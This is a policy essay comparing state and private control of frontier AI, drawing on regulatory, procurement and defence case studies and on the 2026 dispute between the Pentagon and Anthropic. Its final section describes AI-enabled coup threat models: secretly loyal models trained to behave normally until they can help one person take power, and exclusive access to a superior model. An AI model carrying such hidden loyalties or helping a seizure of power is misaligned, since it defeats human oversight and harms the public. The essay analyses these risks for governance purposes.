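Rocky Flats was a notorious case, so it can't show whether governments usually break the rules they set more than companies do. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this with two American environmental laws that apply to both.

For clean air, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, most of them public utilities. They compared public and private facilities in the same state and year, adjusting for factors such as size, past violations, earlier enforcement, and local poverty and unemployment.

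| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violator | 1% less likely | No |
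| A fine for a clean-air violator | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water violator | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps in behavior are real but small. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, so "9 percent more likely" means roughly one extra violator for every hundred public facilities. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the difference in fines is statistically significant.

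Konisky and Teodoro think the reasons are political. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but a city utility has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. When a regulator fines a public agency, the people it is meant to protect pay the fine, and the EPA could not realistically shut down the Navy. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam.

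There are two reasons to be careful with these results. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large sources of air pollution, not just power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. Governments may also tend to own the facilities that are hardest to run, and the adjustments may not fully account for that.

The biggest problem in applying the study to AI is that most of the public facilities belonged to towns and counties. Federal agencies owned 137 of about 4,300, or 3 percent. A town's water utility faces state and federal inspectors who don't work for the mayor. A federal AI project and its inspectors might all answer to the same president. That would probably make enforcement even weaker, but the study can't show that.

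It also doesn't follow that governments should sell everything. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) also suggests more help and stronger incentives for public agencies. Earnhart and Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* suggests that managers of public sewage plants may even respond more strongly than private managers when regulators do act.

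### Reactors before and after their sale

Another study mostly compares two kinds of private nuclear reactor owner, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that private owners run reactors more safely than governments do.

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's power reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) asked whether reactors became less safe under their new owners. She used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that stayed with regulated utilities. If the reactors with new owners had three fewer fires a year and the others had one fewer, the estimated effect of the ownership change would be two fewer fires a year.

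An earlier version, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors and uses NRC records. After reactors changed owners, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17 percent, fires by 46 percent, and serious enforcement actions by 35 percent. These estimates were imprecise, partly because such events are rare. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more chances to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, the three drops were 28, 54 and 42 percent, and the first and last were statistically significant.

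Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns cost the new owners more. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces electricity for 2.17 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the market price is 4.05 cents because that is what a fossil-fuel plant costs to run. These were typical running costs at the time. Each day the reactor is down, its owner loses:

24 million kilowatt-hours × 1.88 cents ≈ $450,000

A regulated utility could often pass some of that loss on to its customers, but the new owner couldn't, so it had a stronger reason to prevent the faults that shut reactors down.

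The result may not be robust. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns, and found much smaller effects. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or ended the data before 2008. Also, nobody could measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

Even if Hausman is right, the study provides little evidence about state ownership. Most of the sellers were companies with private shareholders, and the NRC inspected the reactors before and after the sales. The sales changed how the owners earned their money. Like the old utilities, a state AI laboratory with a guaranteed budget would lose little money from a shutdown.

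Hausman also stresses that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Heron's maker has no such regulator. A reactor stops earning money when it trips, but Heron can keep serving paying customers after helping a criminal break into a hospital's network.

### What the regulator missed on the 737 MAX

Boeing's regulator was a separate agency that held no shares in the company and could ground its aircraft. Two 737 MAX airliners still crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a bad reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

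The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do much of the certification of their own aircraft. Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, check and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. This arrangement makes some sense, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could never have hired enough people to replace them.

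But the FAA then depended on Boeing to tell it about anything important. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so it could act at low speeds and move the tail about four times as far. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA made a serious mistake of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months later.

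The public knows all this because accident investigators, an international panel of aviation regulators and a committee of the House of Representatives published what they found. The committee released internal Boeing messages and a 2016 company survey of employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. If the MAX had been a secret military aircraft, the public might still have learned of the crashes but probably wouldn't have seen many of those documents.

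AI companies have a similar advantage over anyone who checks them. If Heron's maker retrained it to be much better at hacking after the testers had finished, the testers could find out only if they had the right to test it again or an engineer was willing to tell them.

### When the tester also wants to use the model

The NSA decides which models exceed the government's secret threshold for hacking ability, and it reportedly uses one of Anthropic's models for its own hacking. This conflict of interest can make the agency stricter as well as more lenient. The government can get early access to any model the NSA declares covered, so the agency has a reason to set the threshold low.

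The conflict gets worse when the testers find a flaw. Suppose they discover that a hidden instruction in a document can make Heron send its user's files to a stranger. The NSA could tell the company, which would make every customer safer, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on any foreign ministry that uses Heron.

The government already faces this choice with flaws in ordinary software. Under a process that the White House made public in 2017, officials from several agencies, including the Commerce Department, discuss whether to tell the manufacturer. The NSA takes part and runs the secretariat. Before the process took its present form, the NSA reportedly waited more than five years to tell Microsoft about a Windows flaw it was using. That flaw later made the WannaCry attack possible.

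An agency that depends on Heron has good reason to find out whether it is reliable. The NSA would want to know if Heron invented facts or ignored orders. It would have less reason to care whether Heron gave dangerous advice to teenagers, because its own analysts would never ask for such advice.

### When the regulator owns shares

Suppose the government accepted OpenAI's proposed gift of shares, worth about $42.6 billion, then blocked a dangerous release, and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth. The government would lose about $4.3 billion, less than six hours of federal spending, and a sensible president wouldn't risk a catastrophe to avoid that loss.

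The political pressure could be stronger than the financial motive. If a public fund paid dividends to citizens, as Sam Altman has suggested, a president who blocked a release would also cut voters' payments, and the company would point this out. A government with shares in OpenAI but none in Anthropic would also have a reason to be stricter with Anthropic, and even if it treated both fairly, Anthropic might not believe it. Equal stakes in every company would remove the favoritism, but the government would still gain when the whole industry did well.

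Volkswagen is a partial example, since the German state of Lower Saxony holds about a fifth of the company's votes and has two seats on its supervisory board. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests, until American researchers and regulators exposed it in 2015. That year, Lower Saxony's premier let Volkswagen review a speech about the scandal before he gave it, though he said the company had only checked the facts.

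The case is weak evidence that the shares caused any leniency. The agency that approved the cars was federal and owned no part of Volkswagen, and the software also fooled American regulators for years. But the case does show why people distrust a government that owns part of a company it is supposed to police.

### The Pentagon's test office

The best American example of a government being strict with itself may be the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because many members thought the armed services were too easy on their own weapons. The office approves plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions and judges the results. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, and the office has publicly criticized expensive programs such as the F-35 fighter for years.

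In late 2024 the office issued a manual on testing military systems that use AI, and the Pentagon has since bought frontier models from several companies.

On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office may well have had some waste. The armed services have their own testers, but they work for the services that want the weapons, and Congress set up the office to solve that problem. CNN reported that the cuts followed concerns inside the government about the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense program.

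As of 2026, the law still requires the director to report to Congress before a major weapon goes into full production. The office must carry out this duty, its main one, with about half the staff it had when Hegseth arrived. It can still publish a damning report on an AI system, but it will have fewer engineers to notice when a contractor's test was too easy.

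## Does government funding keep costs under control?

Government funding doesn't control costs by itself. Much depends on who pays when the work costs more than expected. NASA and the Pentagon have written contracts under which either the agency or the contractor pays for overruns, and both approaches have sometimes failed badly.

### Who pays for an overrun?

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum and the contractor bears any overrun. An incentive contract falls between the two. Both sides agree on a target cost and a target fee, then adjust the fee by a formula:

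fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose the government orders a new version of Heron at a target cost of $10 billion and a fee of $0.8 billion. Training goes badly, and the work costs $15 billion. If the contractor's share is 30 percent, its fee in billions of dollars is:

0.8 + 0.3 × (10 − 15) = −0.7

The contractor loses $0.7 billion, and the government pays the remaining $14.3 billion. The table compares this with the other two contracts and shows what the government would pay if the work went well and cost only $8 billion.

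| Contract | Government pays if the work costs $15 billion | Contractor's profit or loss | Government pays if the work costs $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus with a fixed fee | $15.8 billion | $0.8 billion profit | $8.8 billion |
| Incentive, 30% share, no price ceiling | $14.3 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $9.4 billion |
| Fixed price | $10.8 billion | $4.2 billion loss | $10.8 billion |

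This makes a fixed price look slightly better than it is, because a contractor that expected problems would have asked for more than $10.8 billion. Real incentive contracts also often have a price ceiling. With a $12 billion ceiling, the government would pay that amount and the contractor would lose $3 billion.

The contract also affects how much of the cost of safety testing the contractor bears. If the contractor runs another $100 million of tests on Heron, its profit falls by $100 million under a fixed price, by $30 million under the incentive contract, and not at all under cost-plus. That is an argument for cost-plus when nobody knows in advance how much testing a system will need, but cost-plus also gives the contractor no financial reason to cut waste.

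NASA's second mobile launcher, a tower for assembling and launching Moon rockets, is a recent example. *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), by the agency's inspector general, traces how a $383 million cost-plus contract with Bechtel grew to almost $1.6 billion before NASA stopped the work in February. NASA had to pay the extra costs that arose because Bechtel had underestimated the job and because NASA had signed the contract before it knew the final requirements for the rocket stage the tower was meant to serve.

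Part of Bechtel's fee depended on how officials rated its performance, which was supposed to keep the company careful. The inspector general questioned nearly $6 million of these award fees because NASA had paid them despite poor work. But that was about 0.5% of the overrun, so withholding it probably wouldn't have changed much.

### Falcon 9 and NASA's Moon rocket

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is the usual example of how much a more commercial approach can save. In 2010, NASA estimated the rocket's cost using its standard cost model. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) reports estimates of $3.977 billion under NASA's traditional method and $1.695 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX claimed in SpaceNews that it had developed the rocket for "just over $300 million", about one thirteenth of the higher estimate.

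That ratio exaggerates the savings. After visiting SpaceX, NASA staff corrected the inputs and got $1.383 billion for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed price. The fixed-price figure also leaves out the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for surprises. Taking those out of the cost-plus figure too gives, in millions of dollars:

1,383 − 104 − 94 − 285 = 900

On a like-for-like basis, the model estimated that a traditional cost-plus contract would cost about twice as much as a fixed-price one. But much of that difference came from the analysts' assumptions. They assumed stable requirements and an efficient team for the fixed-price case, and the opposite for the cost-plus case. They gave the most weight to the assumption that a fixed-price contractor would work without government oversight.

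SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence than the model. NASA didn't investigate the gap in detail, but it noted that the size of SpaceX's workforce supported the company's claim. SpaceX attributed its low costs to having a small workforce, using few facilities and making parts itself. It estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit.

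NASA developed the Space Launch System (SLS), its own Moon rocket, in the traditional way, relying heavily on cost-plus contracts. NASA's acting inspector general told Congress that the first four Artemis missions would cost at least $4.2 billion per launch (Scott, 2024, *Key Challenges Facing NASA's Artemis Campaign*). That covers the rocket, the Orion crew capsule and the ground systems, but not the $42 billion NASA had already spent developing them. Spreading that development cost over the four launches would add $10.5 billion to each.

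SLS is much more powerful than Falcon 9 and has to send people to the Moon, so comparing their prices doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts. Other customers' decisions are better evidence. NASA hoped to halve the $2.5 billion contract cost of each SLS rocket, partly by selling launches to the Pentagon and private companies, but Scott reported that they had declined because cheaper rockets were available.

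### Starliner's fixed price

In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing ($4.2 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion) to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner capsule has carried a crew once. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried a crew in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

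On that flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and it temporarily could not fully control its movement. Seven of the eight parts that distribute helium in the propulsion system also leaked (SpaceQ, 2026). NASA decided that Starliner wasn't safe enough to bring its two astronauts home and returned it empty. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for 8 to 14 days, came back on a SpaceX capsule about nine months after launch.

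The fixed price mostly protected NASA's budget. Boeing's extra costs passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA still paid something for Boeing's problems. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the cost of the failed test at about $200 million, and the agency paid SpaceX $17 million to bring other flights forward. NASA OIG also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorized further flights that might never happen.

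The fixed price did much less for safety. NASA's investigators concluded that its "hands-off contract approach" had limited what it knew about Starliner's development. From early in the design, the propulsion system lacked the required backups for the burn that brings a crew home, and SpaceQ reports that nobody identified this flaw until shortly before the crewed flight. NASA also didn't use its limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, which would have helped it analyze failures in testing. The oversight that NASA had counted as an expense in its cost model turned out to be useful.

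Officials were also under pressure that had little to do with the contract's price. NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. According to The Space Review, witnesses told the investigators that program managers seemed to believe they could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA then took 21 months to classify the flight as its most serious type of mishap.

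Fixed-price contracts don't necessarily make spacecraft unsafe. Crew Dragon flew under one and has a good record, while two Shuttle crews died under traditional NASA management. Under a fixed price, safety depends on the contractor's habits and the customer's vigilance, and both were poor in Starliner's case.

An AI contractor could hide a weakness more easily than Boeing could. Starliner's thruster failures were obvious to observers, and Boeing had to pay for repairs and further tests. If Heron gives dangerous help only rarely, a contractor already losing money could skip the tests that would reveal it, and the customer might not notice the fault for months.

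### How firm is a fixed price?

A fixed price protects the government only while the contractor can afford to lose money and officials are willing to let that happen. Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46, an Air Force refueling plane, for $4.9 billion and has had to pay everything above that. Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026) reports Boeing's losses so far as roughly $8 billion, which few companies could survive.

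NASA gave up its protection against cost overruns on a module for a planned space station near the Moon. In 2021 it moved Northrop Grumman, which was designing the module, to a fixed-price contract worth $1.3 billion. Three years later, NASA OIG reports, the agency said a fixed price was difficult to administer for a development project and switched to a cost-plus contract. The contract's value rose to $1.8 billion. By the time NASA stopped the work in April 2026, Northrop Grumman was dealing with corrosion throughout the module's main structure.

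### The Navy's secret bomber

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the Navy wanted to fly from aircraft carriers. In 1988 the Navy signed an incentive contract for it with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, with a price ceiling of $4.8 billion. Because the program was highly classified, few people outside it could follow its progress.

On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12's contractors would finish developing the aircraft within the contract's ceiling. GAO later testified that on June 1 the contractors told the Navy they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney announced the cancellation in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991).

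A Navy inquiry described by FAS found that the contractors' own cost reports pointed to an overrun of about $1 billion above the ceiling, but the companies and the Navy's program manager relied instead on optimistic plans for catching up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*, the contractors also had a financial reason for optimism, because the Navy paid them as work progressed and would have reduced those payments if anyone had forecast an overrun.

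People also ignore unfavorable forecasts on open programs, so secrecy can't fully explain the mistake. But it probably made the mistake harder to catch, because outsiders who might have challenged Cheney's testimony couldn't see the cost reports.

Secrecy did clearer damage afterward, when the two sides went to court over who was at fault. In *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision*, Chesney (2011) describes General Dynamics' argument that it fell behind only because the government didn't share what it knew about stealth. The courts couldn't test that claim without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously declined to rule for either side. Fed Circuit Blog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* quotes the Court's reasoning that both "must have assumed the risk" that state secrets would prevent a ruling. The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the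 cancellation.

The same dispute could arise over Heron. If an agency classified the details of a failed test and the contractor then missed its deadline, the contractor could argue that it had never learned what to fix. A court might be unable to examine the test, so taxpayers wouldn't find out who should have paid for the delay.

### Do secret programs overrun more?

Nobody can answer this question from public records. A fair comparison would need original budgets and final costs for a large sample of classified programs, and the government keeps most of those figures secret. In its public budget, the Pentagon folds many classified programs into larger totals or lists them under code names.

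Famous cases are weak evidence. The A-12's contractors eventually revealed an overrun of about $2 billion on a contract ceiling of $4.8 billion, or roughly 40 percent. The publicly documented contract for NASA's second mobile launcher grew by more than 300 percent.

Recent GAO reviews of NASA suggest that openness doesn't guarantee good cost accounting. GAO's *Space Launch System* found in 2023 that NASA had no plan to measure the rocket's production costs. In 2026, GAO was still pressing NASA to estimate the full cost of Artemis III, one of its Moon missions. Congress and the public could at least see that the figures were missing. If a classified AI project had the same gap, a few members of Congress might know about it but be unable to discuss it.

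### The size of a state AI project

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. By comparison, the federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, about half of it for defense.

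*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) converts the costs of the two most famous American projects into today's money by taking the same share of today's GDP. Its figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which the table also uses for the other two rows.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
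| All federal research and development | About $200 billion | About 0.7% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | About 2.4% |

A government that matched Apollo's spending for three years would spend about $732 billion, roughly what these four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has $320 million of announced investments, less than a thousandth of either amount. The companies' figure includes data centers abroad and some spending unrelated to AI.

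Berg and Ho estimate what three years of Apollo-sized spending would buy. They assume that 80 percent of the money goes on hardware and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. One dollar's worth of chips does 22 billion operations a second in the first year. The project then trains a single model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), using 40 percent of the chips' capacity, and doubles their speed by calculating less precisely:

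0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho's main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. They get about 3 × 10²⁹ by a second method, which adds up the chips that American companies were already on course to buy. The chips for the main estimate would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply that by speeding up the construction of power stations that companies had already planned.

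Their estimate assumes strong political support, and they note that it could prove wrong if the project's demand raises chip prices or a war over Taiwan cuts off supplies. Engineers also need time for smaller trial runs before a big one. No such project had begun by late 2026, so the government can no longer complete three years of spending before the end of 2027.

But the companies have kept buying chips, so a government could still pool those chips. Berg and Ho think pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. Pooling would be faster than building everything from scratch, but the public cost would depend heavily on how much the government paid the owners, and the companies' other customers would lose access to the pooled chips.

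A fixed price would offer little protection at this scale. A 50 percent overrun on one year's $244 billion would be $122 billion, as much as OpenAI's largest funding round and about 15 times Boeing's losses on its tanker. No AI company could promise to absorb that. The government could reasonably buy standard chips and buildings at fixed prices, but it would have to bear most of the risk on the research. Buying access to a finished model, as the Pentagon does now, is far cheaper because investors have already paid for the failures.

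### What would it spend on safety?

Berg and Ho's estimate covers chips and power but not safety work. If an Apollo-sized project spent 1 percent of its budget on safety, that would be $2.4 billion a year. The UK AI Security Institute described its funding in 2025 as £66 million a year, so 1 percent would pay for more than 25 institutes of that size.

But pausing the project might cost more than safety salaries and tests. A project spending $244 billion a year spends about $20 billion a month, so a one-month pause to investigate a strange result could cost eight times the annual safety budget. The cost would be lower if the chips could do other useful work during the pause, including safety research. Officials would still have to explain to Congress why the main project had stopped, and a manager who wanted to avoid that conversation would have a strong reason to call the result minor.

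GAO and the responsible department's inspector general could audit the spending if their staff had the right clearances. But the Defense Secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. GAO can't sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The Pentagon would also be an awkward place to put such a project, since it had failed all eight of its department-wide financial audits by the end of 2025.

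Even a full audit of the money wouldn't show whether Heron had become safer. An accountant could confirm that the project had spent $2.4 billion on work labeled as safety, but managers could apply that label to guards, content filters and ordinary product testing. Someone with technical knowledge would have to judge the work itself.

The government could tie part of the contractor's fee to that judgment, as NASA did with Dynetics, which was building an adapter for the SLS rocket on a cost-plus contract. NASA says serious problems began at Dynetics in 2024, but officials rated the company's performance "very good" that year. They didn't lower the rating to "unsatisfactory" until 2025, according to NASA OIG.

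## Does government control concentrate power or check it?

Government control can concentrate power or check it, depending heavily on how much is kept secret. An elected government answers to legislators, judges and voters in ways that a company's chief executive doesn't. But a president who controlled the best AI might be able to avoid answering to any of them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in public about who sets the limits on a model the military already used.

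### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive hacking, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

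In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made much more surveillance possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and military contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

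Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarizes a CNBC report that the military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

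### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. One law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system through the supplier's products. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth had misused this law. The government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and its only justification was a four-page memo. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them.

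An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on September 25, by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

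On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

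No decision on the rehearing had come by late November, so the second designation remained in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it, but Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that this law could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review.

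### Who decides a safety limit?

Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract. The company can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't change or shut down a copy on a military network. The Pentagon could probably have broken either promise without Anthropic finding out.

Restrictions that a company trains into a model are harder for a customer to ignore, and the appeals court counted these against Anthropic. Under the court's reading, a safety feature can itself be the security risk. If Heron's maker sold the Army a version that refused certain attacks, the Army could treat the refusals as grounds for excluding the company, even if the company had been honest about them.

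The Pentagon had a reasonable worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a software company's approval. Amodei is also unelected, and Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military decisions.

But "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch a lot of discretion, because it usually interprets the law first. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and a secret court approved. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it.

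Lin agreed that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". A company acting alone can keep its own model out of work it considers unsafe, but it can't stop the military from using a competitor's model for that work. Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

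### What the law lets a president do

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The act's best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. That helps an agency that wants more of a product, but Hegseth wanted a different contract and possibly a different product.

Commerce Department rules generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, though the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have cited both grounds. Officials could have answered that the same model under a looser contract is the same product. That argument is decent for the two written limits but weak for anything that would require Anthropic to retrain Claude.

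The other main tools have their own limits:

| Tool | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain laws | Exclude a supplier from certain government work | Courts can review the decision |
| Emergency economic powers | Block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | The emergency must come substantially from abroad |
| Export controls | Restrict foreigners' access to a model, as with Fable 5 | Few, because Congress exempted them from most court review |
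| Seizure | Take over a company or its property | Congress must authorize it, and the owner must be paid |

The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under it, a president could freeze a foreign investor's dealings with an AI company, but could confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities against the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, a sign that judges won't accept every use a president finds for it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

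In the main precedent on seizure, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. Several justices gave weight to Congress's earlier decision not to grant such a power after considering it.

Even if Congress agreed, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. Anthropic's share offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. The government might owe compensation even if it took only a copy of the model weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. But owners often have to sue for compensation afterward, and the Treasury pays court judgments from a permanent fund without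 a new vote in Congress. The cost may therefore restrain a determined president less than the need for authorization from Congress does.

The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization", and interprets it as contingency planning. The government has easier ways to pressure a company than nationalizing it. It did not have to pay compensation or win a vote in Congress to label Anthropic a risk.

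### Coups with fewer people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A coup now needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did those jobs, a very small group in a government, an army or an AI company could seize power without them.

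Part of the danger comes from AI systems that openly obey one person. A head of state could use them to replace officials who might object. An AI system could also be secretly loyal. For example, an engineer could train one to behave normally until it can help a particular person take power. The engineer could then use it to build later versions with the same loyalty, which the military might eventually install.

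The third danger is exclusive access. Suppose only ten people can use a version of Heron that is far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anything else. They could set thousands of copies to work on a plan, and nobody outside the group would have an equally good system to help them notice or resist it.

A single state project would make exclusive access more likely because it would have no domestic rivals. It would also put the best AI under a president who already commands the armed forces, whereas a company's chief executive who wanted to seize power by force would first have to acquire military capabilities. But a state project could have better defenses against secret loyalties, since it could vet its engineers, watch them closely and require several agencies to approve changes to the model.

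It would also reduce the number of people in a position to try. Suppose each of five AI companies has a 1 percent chance of a leader who attempts a coup, and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success because the other four have comparable AI. The total risk is about:

5 × 1% × 10% = 0.5%

In an invented example, five projects each have a leader with a 1 percent chance of trying to seize power, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, so the total risk is about 0.5 percent. If one project replaces all five and its leader is just as likely to try, the risk stays the same when an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. Merging the projects therefore reduces the risk only if it makes an attempt less than five times as likely to succeed. Controlling both the army and the only frontier model could easily increase a president's chance of success by more than that.

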